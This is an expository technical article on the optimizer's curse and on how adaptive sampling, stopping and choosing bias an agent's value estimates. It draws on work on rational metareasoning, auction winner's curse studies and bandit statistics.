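# The optimizer's curse and selection bias in beliefs formed by selective deliberation

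## An agent that decides what to think about

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect in which an agent that chooses the option with the highest estimated value gets, on average, less than it expected, even if each estimate is unbiased. This happens because the highest estimate reflects both the option's real value and the error in estimating it, and that error tends to be positive. The effect applies to any agent that chooses this way, such as a company ranking projects, a chess program comparing moves, or a robot comparing routes.

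An agent may also control how it forms its estimates. When its time is limited, it studies some options more closely than others, uses early results to decide what to examine next, and stops when more thought no longer seems worthwhile. This selective deliberation can distort the agent's beliefs before it chooses an option.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate as a tornado approaches. She can run computer simulations, but each one is slow and gives only a noisy estimate of the damage to a single city. Time is short, so she must also decide which simulations to run. The chess match between the computer Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, which the paper also mentions, shows how useful selectivity can be. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions per second and Kasparov about three,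 yet Deep Blue won by only 3.5 to 2.5.

### True values and estimates

Suppose the agent must take one of several options. The true value of option $i$, written $v_i$, is what that option would yield on average if the agent took it. The agent never sees $v_i$. What it has after some deliberation is a value estimate,

$$\hat v_i = v_i + e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the error. The agent does not see the error either, only the sum. To take an estimate at face value is to use $\hat v_i$ as though $e_i$ were zero.

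An estimate is unbiased if its error averages zero over many repetitions of the same deliberation, written $E[e_i \mid v_i] = 0$, where $E$ stands for the average and the bar means "with the true value held fixed". An unbiased estimate can still have large errors, as long as they cancel on average. The usual measure of the errors' size is the variance, which for an unbiased estimate is the average of $e_i^2$. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the values.

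In a simple model from *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), each option is a plan that either succeeds (value 1) or fails (value 0), and each simulation of a plan succeeds with the same probability as the plan itself. If a plan's true value is 0.6 and the agent estimates it by the share of successes in four simulations, the estimate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so it is always wrong. It is still unbiased, because it averages 0.6 over many rounds of four simulations. Its standard deviation is about 0.24, and in roughly one round out of eight all four simulations succeed and the plan looks perfect. With forty simulations per round, the standard deviation drops to about 0.08.

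So far the agent has used only its simulations. It may also know something beforehand about what plans of this kind are usually worth, and a prior is a probability distribution that expresses this knowledge. Hay and colleagues use a very open-minded prior, on which every success frequency between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Once results come in, Bayes' rule combines them with the prior, and the average true value under the updated distribution is the posterior mean. In this model it has a simple form. After $s$ successes in $n$ simulations,

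$$E[v_i \mid s, n] = \frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

With no simulations, this gives 1/2. Three successes out of four give 4/6, or about 0.67, compared with a raw share of 0.75. Thirty out of forty is the same raw share but gives 31/42, or about 0.74, because the prior counts less when there is more evidence.

Both numbers are right on average, the raw share over repeated simulations of one plan and the posterior mean over many plans with the same score. If a plan's true value is 0.6 and the four simulations are repeated many times, the raw share averages 0.6, while the posterior mean averages about 0.57. But among many plans whose true values are spread as the prior describes, those that score three out of four have true values averaging 0.67. Taking the 0.75 at face value would overrate this group as a whole, even though every estimate in it came from an unbiased procedure. An agent about to act knows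 the score but not the true value, so the posterior mean serves it better, provided the prior fairly describes the plans it meets.

### Why a calculation can be noisy

Much deliberation involves no randomness, so it is less natural to speak of noise there than in a simulation with random events. A chess program that evaluates a position runs a fixed procedure on fixed inputs, and the rules of chess already determine which first move is best. Farquhar (2004), in *Incremental Search Algorithms for On-Line Planning*, points out that no practical agent can work out that move, so it must choose under "complexity-induced uncertainty", a term he takes from earlier work. The agent is uncertain because it has not done the calculation and could not finish it.

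Probability can describe this kind of ignorance as well as it describes chance. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015), in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, argue this using the area under the curve $\exp[-\sin^2(3x) - x^2]$ between two fixed limits. Nothing about the curve is random, and a computer can evaluate it at any single point in nanoseconds, but the area has no simple formula. A numerical method evaluates the curve at finitely many points and estimates the area from those values. The trapezoid rule, which is fully deterministic, joins the points with straight lines and adds up the area underneath. Hennig and colleagues show that its answer is exactly the posterior mean of an agent with a particular prior, under which curves are continuous but jagged. The Bayesian version also supplies a standard deviation for the answer.

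That standard deviation is only as reliable as the prior used to compute it. The example used a prior that favors jagged curves, but the actual curve was much smoother, and the error bars did not track the actual errors well as the number of points grew. A prior that favors smooth curves did better. When Hennig and colleagues then integrated a jagged curve, the smooth prior gave overconfident answers and the jagged prior was well calibrated. An agent can therefore be wrong about what its own calculations are likely to return.

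The analogy between calculating and sampling also needs some care at one point. If the agent runs a random simulation twice it gets fresh noise the second time, and averaging the two helps. If it applies the same evaluation function twice to the same chess position it gets the same number with the same error in it, and it learns something new only by computing something different, for instance by looking a move deeper. For such a function "unbiased" has to mean that the errors cancel over the many positions where the agent might use it. With that reading in place, the equation $\hat v_i = v_i + e_i$ covers both cases. Tuisov (2027), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, treats random simulations and the expansion of nodes in a search graph within one such framework: a computation has a cost, it produces an observation, and the observation changes the agent's beliefs. (A node is a state the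 search has reached, and to expand it is to generate the states that can follow.)

### Computations as actions

If computations use resources and differ in usefulness, an agent has a reason to choose among them deliberately. Rational metareasoning is the theory of how it should choose. It treats each computation as an action, selected for its expected benefit to the agent's eventual decision. Hay and colleagues trace the idea to two independent proposals from 1968. Matheson drew on the theory of information value, which measures information by how much it should improve a decision. The statistician I. J. Good wanted to use the same principle to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general formulation and working programs between 1988 and 1991.

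Their central quantity is the value of computation (VOC), which is the expected improvement in the final decision from performing a computation, minus the value of the time and other resources it uses. Suppose one plan looks better than its only rival by 0.30, and the one simulation the agent still has time for can shift either estimate by 0.05 at most. The agent will take the same plan whatever the result, so the simulation can't improve the decision, even if it would teach the agent a good deal about the rival. Tuisov constructs problems in which the most informative computation has an arbitrarily small fraction of the decision value of another available computation.

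*Selecting Computations* treats the choice of what to think about as a formal decision problem. At each step the agent either performs one more computation, which subtracts a fixed amount from its utility, or stops and takes the option with the highest posterior mean. Hay and colleagues prove that an ideal agent performs, on average, no more computations than the gain from perfect information divided by that fixed amount. If knowing all the true values would improve the decision by 0.2, and each computation subtracts 0.01, the average cannot exceed twenty. In a particular case the agent may perform many more than twenty if the results keep cancelling each other out.

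This problem resembles the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot machines ("arms") and learns about each one only by playing it. The gambler keeps the winnings and losses from every play, whereas the deliberating agent's simulated outcomes matter only through their effect on its final choice. Hay and colleagues conclude that rules designed for gamblers therefore examine options that currently look poor too rarely and include no criterion for stopping. Programs still use these rules to guide deliberation, notably in Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves in games such as Go by playing out many randomized continuations.

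Early experiments suggest that choosing computations well can save a lot of work. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) reports an Othello program that soundly beat alpha-beta search, the classical method of skipping branches that cannot affect the result, while expanding significantly fewer nodes. Both programs used the same evaluation function, so the advantage came from the choice of which nodes to expand. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013, dating from 1990) refined the method so that the program could examine successor positions one at a time. The refined program won six games and lost two against alpha-beta search to a depth of six moves, and examined about 76,000 nodes to its opponent's 4.6 million. The sixty-fold difference in nodes is unlikely to be luck, but eight games are too few to say much about playing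 strength.

Tuisov notes that computing the VOC exactly is generally about as hard as solving the original problem. Practical systems therefore use approximations, which have errors of their own.

### Where to look, when to stop, what to choose

Russell's program loops through two steps. It keeps performing the computation with the highest expected net value until no computation has a positive one, and then it takes the move with the highest expected value. These steps involve three decisions: which computation to perform next, when to stop, and which option to take. Farquhar treats them as separate design problems but stresses that the best answer to each depends on the other two. In his experiments on sliding-tile puzzles and grid navigation, better methods for choosing an option, which includes turning an unfinished search into value estimates, improved performance most. Better control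 of where to search and when to stop produced smaller gains.

Statisticians have drawn the same three-way division for reasons that have nothing to do with building agents. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, ask what happens to a plain average when the data themselves influenced how someone collected and used them. They call a rule adaptive if it depends on the results so far, and they distinguish adaptive sampling, adaptive stopping and adaptive choosing. In the terms of a deliberating agent, the contrast looks like this:

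| The agent decides | A rule fixed in advance | A rule that follows the results |
|---|---|---|
| where to look next | simulate each option in turn | simulate the option with the best average more often |
| when to stop | stop after 100 simulations | stop once one option leads another by a set margin |
| what to choose | take an option named beforehand | take the option with the highest average |

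An agent that kept to the middle column throughout would have unbiased averages, but its deliberation would be pointless because nothing it found out could affect what it did. A sensible agent works mostly in the right-hand column, where each rule can by itself bias the averages, and the biases do not all point the same way. Shin and colleagues prove this while assuming little more than that each option's results have a finite mean. Their results hold whether the person collecting the data wants to maximize winnings along the way or only to identify the best option at the end. The theorems therefore also apply to agents that only simulate, as long as each simulation is an independent draw. They fit less closely when an agent expands nodes in a search tree, because one result can bear on many options at once.

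The biases here can arise even when the simulator is fair and the agent records every result correctly and has no preference among the options. They don't require wishful thinking or a sales pitch, which are common reasons people overrate a plan. An average of independent results is unbiased when neither the number of results nor the choice of which average to look at depends on the results. Selective deliberation breaks this condition on purpose, because it gains efficiency by letting the results influence these choices.

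## Why the option that looks best is overestimated

Choosing the option with the highest estimate is enough to bias an agent's expectations, even if the agent follows fixed rules in everything else. Suppose it must choose among five plans like the one simulated earlier, each with a true value of 0.6. To exclude the separate effects of unequal effort, suppose also that it simulates each plan exactly four times. In about half of such rounds, at least one plan succeeds in all four simulations. The highest success rate among the five plans averages about 0.87, so the agent overestimates its chosen plan by about 0.27 on average.

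Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who build models to compare a company's options and recommend the one with the highest estimated value. In their example, a $50,000 consulting study estimates a true value that might cost millions of dollars to calculate properly.

### The derivation

Suppose there are $K$ options with unbiased estimates $\hat v_1, \dots, \hat v_K$. The derivation uses Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least the function's value at the average. The maximum is a convex function. To see this, take two lists of estimates and average them option by option. The largest entry in the averaged list can't exceed the average of the two lists' largest entries, which may belong to different options. Jensen's inequality therefore gives

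$$E\left[\max_i \hat v_i\right] \;\ge\; \max_i E[\hat v_i] \;=\; \max_i v_i,$$

with the true values held fixed. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, use this argument for companies that test several versions of a product and keep the best performer. It also has a plain reading. The highest estimate is never lower than the estimate of the option that is truly best, and that estimate averages the best true value. So the highest estimate must average at least as much.

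The chosen option may also be worth less than the best one, which widens the gap between what the agent expects and what it gets. Write $b$ for the truly best option and $c$ for the chosen one. In every decision,

$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_c - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b.$$

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than $b$, and the right one because no estimate is higher than that of $c$. The last term averages zero because the estimate of $b$ is unbiased, so the expected disappointment on the left can't be negative. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) both give this proof. The latter adds that, ties aside, the expected disappointment is zero only if the agent is certain to pick the best option. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent or follow a particular distribution.

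Choosing the option with the highest estimate can lead to overestimation even when each estimate is unbiased, as a small example from Smith and Winkler shows. Two options have equal true values, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, there are four equally likely cases: both estimates are high, both are low, only the first is high, or only the second is high. The agent picks the option with the higher estimate and so ends up with a high estimate in three of the four cases, which makes the chosen estimate half a unit too high on average. The rejected estimate is half a unit too low on average. The errors still cancel across the two options, but the chosen option gets more of the positive ones.

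Over all rounds, each option's estimates are unbiased. They are too high on average only in the rounds that the option wins, partly because a high error helps it win. The curse doesn't imply a bad choice. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) stresses that the problem is the naive estimate of the decision's value, which is too optimistic. In the example above, both options are equally good, and the agent is still disappointed on average.

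### How large the effect is

In the standard example, $K$ options have equal true values, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The expected disappointment is then the expected value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, and it grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the errors. If the errors in a company's project valuations have a standard deviation of $2 million, choosing the best-looking of three equally good projects leads to an average disappointment of about $1.7 million.

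| Number of options $K$ | Expected disappointment | $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ | With the correction term below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.63 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 | 2.11 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 4.88 |

Smith and Winkler give the figures for two, three and ten options. Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, in a passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, puts the disappointment for thirty options at around twice the standard deviation. The disappointment grows fastest over the first few options. A second option adds 0.56 standard deviations and a third adds 0.28, but a tenth adds only about 0.05.

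There are exact formulas for small numbers of options, such as $1/\sqrt{\pi}$ for two, but *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin* (2019) notes that no closed form appears to be known for general $K$. For large $K$ the usual approximation is $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. One can derive it as an upper bound by applying Jensen's inequality again, this time to the exponential function. For any positive number $t$,

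$$e^{\,t\,E[\max_i e_i]} \;\le\; E\left[e^{\,t \max_i e_i}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} E\left[e^{\,t e_i}\right] \;=\; K e^{t^2/2}.$$

(Here the plain $e$ is the base of natural logarithms and $e_i$ is the error of option $i$.) The middle step replaces the largest of $K$ positive terms with their sum, and the last uses a standard formula for the normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

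$$E\left[\max_i e_i\right] \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{t} + \frac{t}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln K}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$.

As a bound this holds for every $K$, and also for correlated errors. As an approximation it improves very slowly. It is 39% too high for ten options, 28% too high for thirty, and still 8% too high for a million. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives a more accurate version,

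$$E\left[\max_i e_i\right] \approx \sqrt{2\ln K} - \frac{\ln\ln K + \ln 4\pi - 2\gamma}{\sqrt{8\ln K}},$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. This is about 6% too high for ten options and 1% too high for a thousand.

The whole distribution of the maximum also approaches its limiting shape slowly. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) calls the convergence "extremely slow" and cites a 1979 result by Hall that, with the usual scaling, the error shrinks no faster than $(\ln\ln K)^2/\ln K$. That ratio falls only from 0.54 at a thousand options to 0.50 at a million. The exact values in the table are a better guide than the limit theorems for the numbers of options an agent is likely to compare.

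### Two ways to measure the overestimate

The options in the standard example are all equally good, so it doesn't matter whether one compares the winning estimate with the chosen option's true value or with the best option's. When true values differ, these are two separate benchmarks. Jensen's inequality concerns the gap to the best option's value, $\hat v_c - v_b$, whereas the agent's disappointment is the gap to the chosen option's own value, $\hat v_c - v_c$. Berman and colleagues call these the "global" and the "selective" winner's curse. Subtracting $v_b$ and adding it back shows how they are related:

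$$\underbrace{\hat v_c - v_c}_{\text{disappointment}} \;=\; \underbrace{(\hat v_c - v_b)}_{\text{gap to the best option}} \;+\; \underbrace{(v_b - v_c)}_{\text{regret}}.$$

The two overestimates differ by exactly the regret. This holds in every single decision, and therefore on average too.

Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 8, but the agent estimates them at 9.5 and 11. It chooses B, expecting 11, and gets 8, so its disappointment is 3. Of that, 1 is the amount by which the estimate for B exceeds the value of the best option, A, and 2 is the value lost by choosing B instead of A. *The Optimizer's Windfall* (2026) states the averaged version of the same identity for optimization problems with sampled data. Authors use somewhat different terms, and Ben-Haim calls this disappointment "regret".

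An agent that wants to know what it will get needs the chosen option's own value as its benchmark. Berman and colleagues give the example of a large study that compares many interventions to put one into practice. The organizers have to judge whether the chosen intervention's results will justify the cost, and the value of a better intervention they failed to identify doesn't help them judge that.

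### When the true values differ

Smith and Winkler also examined three options with true values of $-\Delta$, $0$ and $+\Delta$, again with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The disappointment figures in the 2006 paper were wrong, and *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them. At $\Delta = 1$, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as originally printed.

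| Separation $\Delta$ | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment (corrected) | Figure printed in 2006 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1.6 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation model. Judging by the identity above, the original program probably subtracted the best option's true value where it should have subtracted the chosen option's. At a separation of 1.0, the agent takes the middle option about 22% of the time, losing 1, and the worst option about 5% of the time, losing 2. Its expected regret is therefore about 0.32, which matches the difference between the two published figures. The other rows also fit, to within rounding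 and simulation error. The old numbers still circulate, for instance in Ben-Haim's notes from 2019.

With the correction, the curse is more persistent than it first appeared. When neighboring options are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one almost three times out of four, but nearly two-thirds of the original disappointment remains. The disappointment becomes small only when the options are so far apart that the agent rarely chooses wrongly.

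Disappointment and regret also change differently as the gap between the options' true values grows, so an agent's disappointment is a poor guide to how badly it chose. Disappointment is greatest when the true values are equal, but regret is then zero because no choice is wrong. Regret rises to about a third of a standard deviation at separations of 0.6 to 1.0, then falls because larger differences are easier to detect.

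When errors are independent and normal with the same standard deviation, expected disappointment is greatest if all options have the same true value. Disappointment is the error in the chosen estimate, so it can't exceed the largest error among the options. When the true values are equal, the agent always picks the option with the largest error, so disappointment reaches that limit. When they differ, the agent may pick an option with a smaller error because its true value is higher. The expected largest error is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ standard deviations, so this is also an upper bound on expected disappointment, whatever the true values are.

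### Shared errors

So far the errors have been independent, but estimates of related options often share a source of error. Smith and Winkler mention an oil company that compares several ways of developing the same field. Each estimate uses the same figure for the amount of oil in the ground, and if that figure is too high, every plan looks too good. Such an error doesn't help one plan beat another, so choosing the best-looking plan doesn't select for it.

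In the earlier example with two options, the expected disappointment disappears if both estimates are always too high together or too low together, because the chosen one is then too high half the time and too low half the time. If one is always too high when the other is too low, the agent always picks the one that is too high, and the expected disappointment doubles from half a unit to a whole unit.

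If the errors are normal, the cases in between have a simple formula. Suppose the true values are equal and every pair of errors has the same correlation $\rho$, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Each error is then the sum of a shared part, which accounts for a fraction $\rho$ of the variance, and a part specific to its option. Only the specific parts affect the choice, so the expected disappointment is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times its value for independent errors. For example, sharing three-quarters of the variance halves the expected disappointment. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* gives a more general inequality for normal errors with any pattern of correlation, in which the expected maximum error can't increase if the average squared difference doesn't increase for any pair of errors.

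Options that are variations on one plan tend to have similar true values, which increases the curse, and shared errors, which reduce it. The net effect depends on how much of the error is shared. Ten equally good variants whose errors have a correlation of 0.75 give an expected disappointment of 0.77 standard deviations, less than the 0.85 for three equally good options with unrelated errors. Sharing errors reduces only the average disappointment. The oil company's estimate for its chosen plan can still be far off, but the shared part of the error is as likely to make it too low as too high.

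### From oil auctions to single agents

Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. Capen, Clapp and Campbell (1971) tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Excluding the years before 1950, when land was cheaper, the investments had paid less than a local credit union. Companies bought these rights in sealed auctions, and the engineers proposed that each company tended to win the tracts it had overvalued. Its estimates could be right on average for all the tracts it bid on and still be too high for those it won. A few years later, *On Competitive Bidding* supported this hypothesis with a mathematical model and showed that it held much more generally.

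Evidence from the leases is less clear. Thaler reports that a 1983 study of 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value. A 1987 study of the same sales used different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices and concluded that the companies would have made a profit. Even so, 12 of the 18 companies and consortiums that bid most often would have earned more by bidding less. Low returns could also come from general optimism about oil, which would bias the estimates themselves.

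A classroom experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson makes that explanation unlikely in at least one setting. Business students bid for jars of coins or other small objects, each jar worth $8. Their estimates of a jar's value averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The estimates varied so much that the highest bidders overpaid even though the students underestimated the value on average.

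Other authors found the same effect inside single organizations. Brown (1974) considered a firm that reviews many investment projects and adopts a few. The adopted projects tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections are unbiased for the full set. Harrison and March (1984) called the gap between estimate and outcome "postdecision surprise" and showed that disappointment follows when a decision involves great uncertainty or many alternatives. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, cites a survey in which 80% of financial officers considered revenue forecasts for proposed projects too high. About 37% thought this was intentional and 36% blamed inexperience. Selection alone would make the forecasts for adopted projects too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) turned these observations into a general result about choosing by estimated value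 and proposed a Bayesian remedy.

In an auction, each bidder has one estimate of the same object, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. The winner usually doesn't know the other estimates and has to infer from winning that they were probably lower. A single agent choosing among its own options does the selecting itself, so it knows all the estimates and how many there are.

A bidder also pays a price that depends on the bids, so it can lose money. Thaler distinguishes this from a milder version of the winner's curse, in which the winner makes a smaller profit than it expected. The optimizer's curse corresponds to the milder version because an agent doesn't pay its own estimate to take an option.

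When more companies bid in an auction, each has to bid more aggressively to win, but each also has more reason to think that a winning estimate is too high. In experiments by Kagel and Levin, groups of three to five bidders made about 65% of the profit that theory predicted. Groups of six or seven lost $0.88 per auction when theory predicted a profit of $4.68, because they raised their bids when they should have lowered them. A single agent choosing among options has nobody to outbid, so having more options should only make it more cautious about the highest estimate.

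The bidders in these auctions all compete for the same object, so a high estimate doesn't identify a better one. An agent's options usually differ in value, so a high estimate is partly a sign of real quality. Thaler illustrates this with a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates it interviews, the better the person it hires will be, and the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations.

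## How allocating and stopping deliberation biases beliefs

In the calculations so far, every option received the same fixed amount of study. A selective agent instead drops a plan that fails its first simulations and keeps simulating one that succeeds, so the number of results in each plan's average depends on the results themselves.

### A second look at good news

Suppose two options each have a true value of 0, and each simulation returns +1 or −1 with equal chance. The agent simulates each option once, and simulates an option a second time only if its first result was +1.

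Take one option by itself. Half the time the first result is −1, and the average stays there. Otherwise the agent looks again, and the second result either leaves the average at +1 or brings it down to 0. The expected average is therefore

$$\tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac14(0) + \tfrac14(+1) = -0.25.$$

The simulations are fair, yet the average is too low by 0.25, because the agent double-checks good news and accepts bad news.

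Now the agent takes the option with the higher average. The two averages are both −1 with probability 1/4. At least one is +1 with probability $1 - (3/4)^2 = 7/16$, and the higher average is 0 with probability 5/16. The higher average therefore has an expected value of $7/16 - 4/16 = 3/16$, or about +0.19. Both options are worth 0, so this is also the agent's expected disappointment.

The table compares the agent with two simpler ones, one that simulates each option exactly once, as in Smith and Winkler's two-option example, and one that simulates each exactly twice. It shows each agent's expected value for the higher average, depending on how the first simulations came out.

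| First results | Chance | One simulation each | Second simulation only after +1 | Two simulations each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both +1 | 1/4 | +1 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| One +1, one −1 | 1/2 | +1 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Both −1 | 1/4 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Overall | | +0.50 | +0.19 | +0.375 |

A second look at an option that scored +1 can only lower its average, and the selective agent skips the second looks at −1 options that could only have raised theirs. In this case, the overestimate comes from choosing between the options, and the extra scrutiny of promising ones reduces it. If the agent had settled on one option beforehand, its estimate would have been 0.25 too low on average.

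The selective agent's estimate is less biased than that of the agent that simulates everything twice, but it is also less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.69 compared with 0.50. For both agents, the winning average is +1 in 7 rounds out of 16. The selective agent has a lower bias because its winning average is −1 in 4 rounds out of 16, compared with 1 for the other agent, and these underestimates offset more of the overestimates. It also needs only three simulations on average instead of four.

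The bias is worse if the agent does the opposite, accepting a first result of +1 and simulating an option again only after a −1. Each average is then 0.25 too high, and the higher of the two is 0.69 too high. For an agent that simulates each option once and stops, the higher result is only 0.50 too high, so more deliberation can increase the overestimate if the agent directs it at the wrong options.

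### The covariance formula

Shin and colleagues give an exact formula for the bias of a single option's average. Let $N_i$ be the number of times the agent has simulated option $i$ by the end, and $\hat v_i$ the average of those results. The sum of the results is $\hat v_i N_i$. If the agent decides when to simulate using only what it has already seen, and $E[N_i]$ is finite, then

$$E[\hat v_i N_i] = v_i\,E[N_i].$$

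This generalizes a classical result known as Wald's identity. A gambler in a fair game can't expect to come out ahead by choosing when to play, and in the same way an agent can't raise the expected total of fair results by choosing when to look. It can distort the average, because it divides the total by a number that depends on the results. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so the identity rearranges to

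$$E[\hat v_i] - v_i = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat v_i, N_i)}{E[N_i]}.$$

If high averages tend to go with many simulations, the covariance is positive and the bias is downward, but if they tend to go with few, the bias is upward.

In the example above, the agent simulates each option 1.5 times on average. To get the covariance, multiply each possible average by the amount by which the number of simulations differs from 1.5, and weight by the probabilities:

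$$\tfrac12(-1)(-0.5) + \tfrac14(0)(0.5) + \tfrac14(1)(0.5) = 0.375.$$

Dividing by 1.5 and changing the sign gives −0.25, as before.

The formula also explains why stopping on good news has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent simulates a plan with a 0.6 chance of success until it first succeeds, then stops. The plan's average is 1 if the first success comes on the first attempt, 1/2 if it comes on the second, and so on, so high averages now go with few simulations. Shin and colleagues work out the expected average for any success rate. For 0.6 it is about 0.77, which is 0.17 too high. They also cite a 1968 proof by Starr and Woodroofe that the final average is always biased upward if an agent stops as soon as the average rises above some upper boundary and is certain to stop eventually. The boundary can have any shape as long as the agent fixes it in advance.

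### When each rule biases upward or downward

The covariance formula applies to an option that someone picked out in advance. To include the agent's choice, Shin and colleagues imagine a table that contains every result before deliberation starts. Each option has a column, and each time the agent simulates an option it reads the next entry in that column. They then ask what would happen if one entry were higher and everything else stayed the same. They call a rule "optimistic" if the higher result favors the option in one of these ways:

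| A higher result for an option makes the agent | Type of rule | Bias of the average |
|---|---|---|
| simulate that option more often | optimistic sampling | downward |
| stop deliberating sooner | optimistic stopping | upward |
| more inclined to choose that option | optimistic choosing | upward |

Each row assumes that the other two rules don't depend on the results. The first two rows refer to a fixed option, and the last refers to the chosen option.

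The reason is how much weight each result gets in the final estimate. Each of an option's results gets weight $1/N$ if the agent chooses that option after $N$ simulations of it, and no weight otherwise. After a high result, optimistic sampling increases $N$, which lowers that result's weight, while optimistic stopping reduces $N$, which raises it. Optimistic choosing makes the result more likely to get any weight.

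The proof makes this precise by comparing two independent draws, $x$ and $x'$, for the same entry of the table. Write $w(x)$ for the weight the entry would get if its value were $x$. If a higher value never lowers the weight, then

$$\big(w(x) - w(x')\big)(x - x') \ge 0,$$

because both factors have the same sign or one of them is zero. The average of this product is twice the covariance between the weight and the result, so high results count for at least as much as low ones. The agent's decision to read an entry depends only on earlier results, never on the entry itself. One can therefore add up the effects of all the entries, and the final estimate can't be too low on average. If higher values never raise the weight, the inequality reverses and the estimate can't be too high.

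An agent that uses all three kinds of rule at once is subject to both upward and downward biases, and the table isn't enough to determine which is larger. The net direction depends on whether a higher result raises or lowers its own weight once the agent has sampled, stopped and chosen.

Stopping can also exaggerate the difference between two options. Shin and colleagues simulated an agent that samples options A and B in turn and stops once A is far enough ahead, or after 200 samples. A's average was too high and B's too low, whether the options were equally good or A was better. The biases were larger when A was better, because the agent then stopped sooner and had fewer results to average.

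A companion paper, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, adds another source of bias, called rewinding, in which the agent uses an estimate from an earlier point in its deliberation, chosen with hindsight. Suppose the agent simulates an option worth 0 exactly twice, with results of +1 or −1 as before, but reports the highest running average it saw. The report is too high by 0.25 on average, even though sampling and stopping both followed a fixed plan.

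### An option fixed in advance and an option chosen

The downward bias from sampling has received the most attention. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved that this bias occurs under two conditions. The first, "Exploit", is that if the agent would sample an option, it would also sample it if the option had a higher average from the same number of results. The second, "Independence of Irrelevant Options", is that when the agent doesn't sample an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it samples. Under these conditions, each option's average at a fixed time is too low in expectation, unless the number of times the option is sampled doesn't depend on its own results.

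They explain that an option that has been lucky so far gets more samples, which pull its average back toward the true value, while an unlucky option gets few, so its average stays low.

Nie and colleagues argue that the bias should be largest when a single bad result can lead the agent to take many fewer samples of an option. They expect it to be smaller when an option is far behind the rest, because the agent will neglect it whatever its next result is, or when two options are nearly level, because a bad result has little lasting effect. In tests with two options worth 1.0 and 0.75, and results with a standard deviation of 1, they report biases of −0.25 to −0.29 after eight samples, which are about as large as the true difference between the options.

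Although the theorem implies that each option is underestimated on average, it does not rule out the optimizer's curse. It applies to an option and a time fixed in advance, whereas the option with the highest average differs from one run to the next. Nie and colleagues tested a greedy rule, which always samples the option with the highest average so far, on five options. After 100 samples, all five averages were too low in only 8% of runs. In nearly all the others, the agent had at least one overestimated option to pick.

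Nie and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the apparent best option's average is still likely to be too high. Shin and colleagues nevertheless consider the earlier paper's title misleading for practitioners, who might trust the averages of the options an algorithm favored. The two-option example shows that there is no contradiction, since each option's average is 0.25 too low, while the higher of the two averages is 0.19 too high.

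### Bandit algorithms in simulation

Many programs use one of two standard rules to choose which option to sample next. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods add a bonus to each option's average, larger for options with fewer samples, and sample the option with the highest total. Thompson sampling draws one value from each option's posterior distribution and samples the option with the highest draw. The downward bias can remain under both rules, even though they give neglected options some chance of being sampled again.

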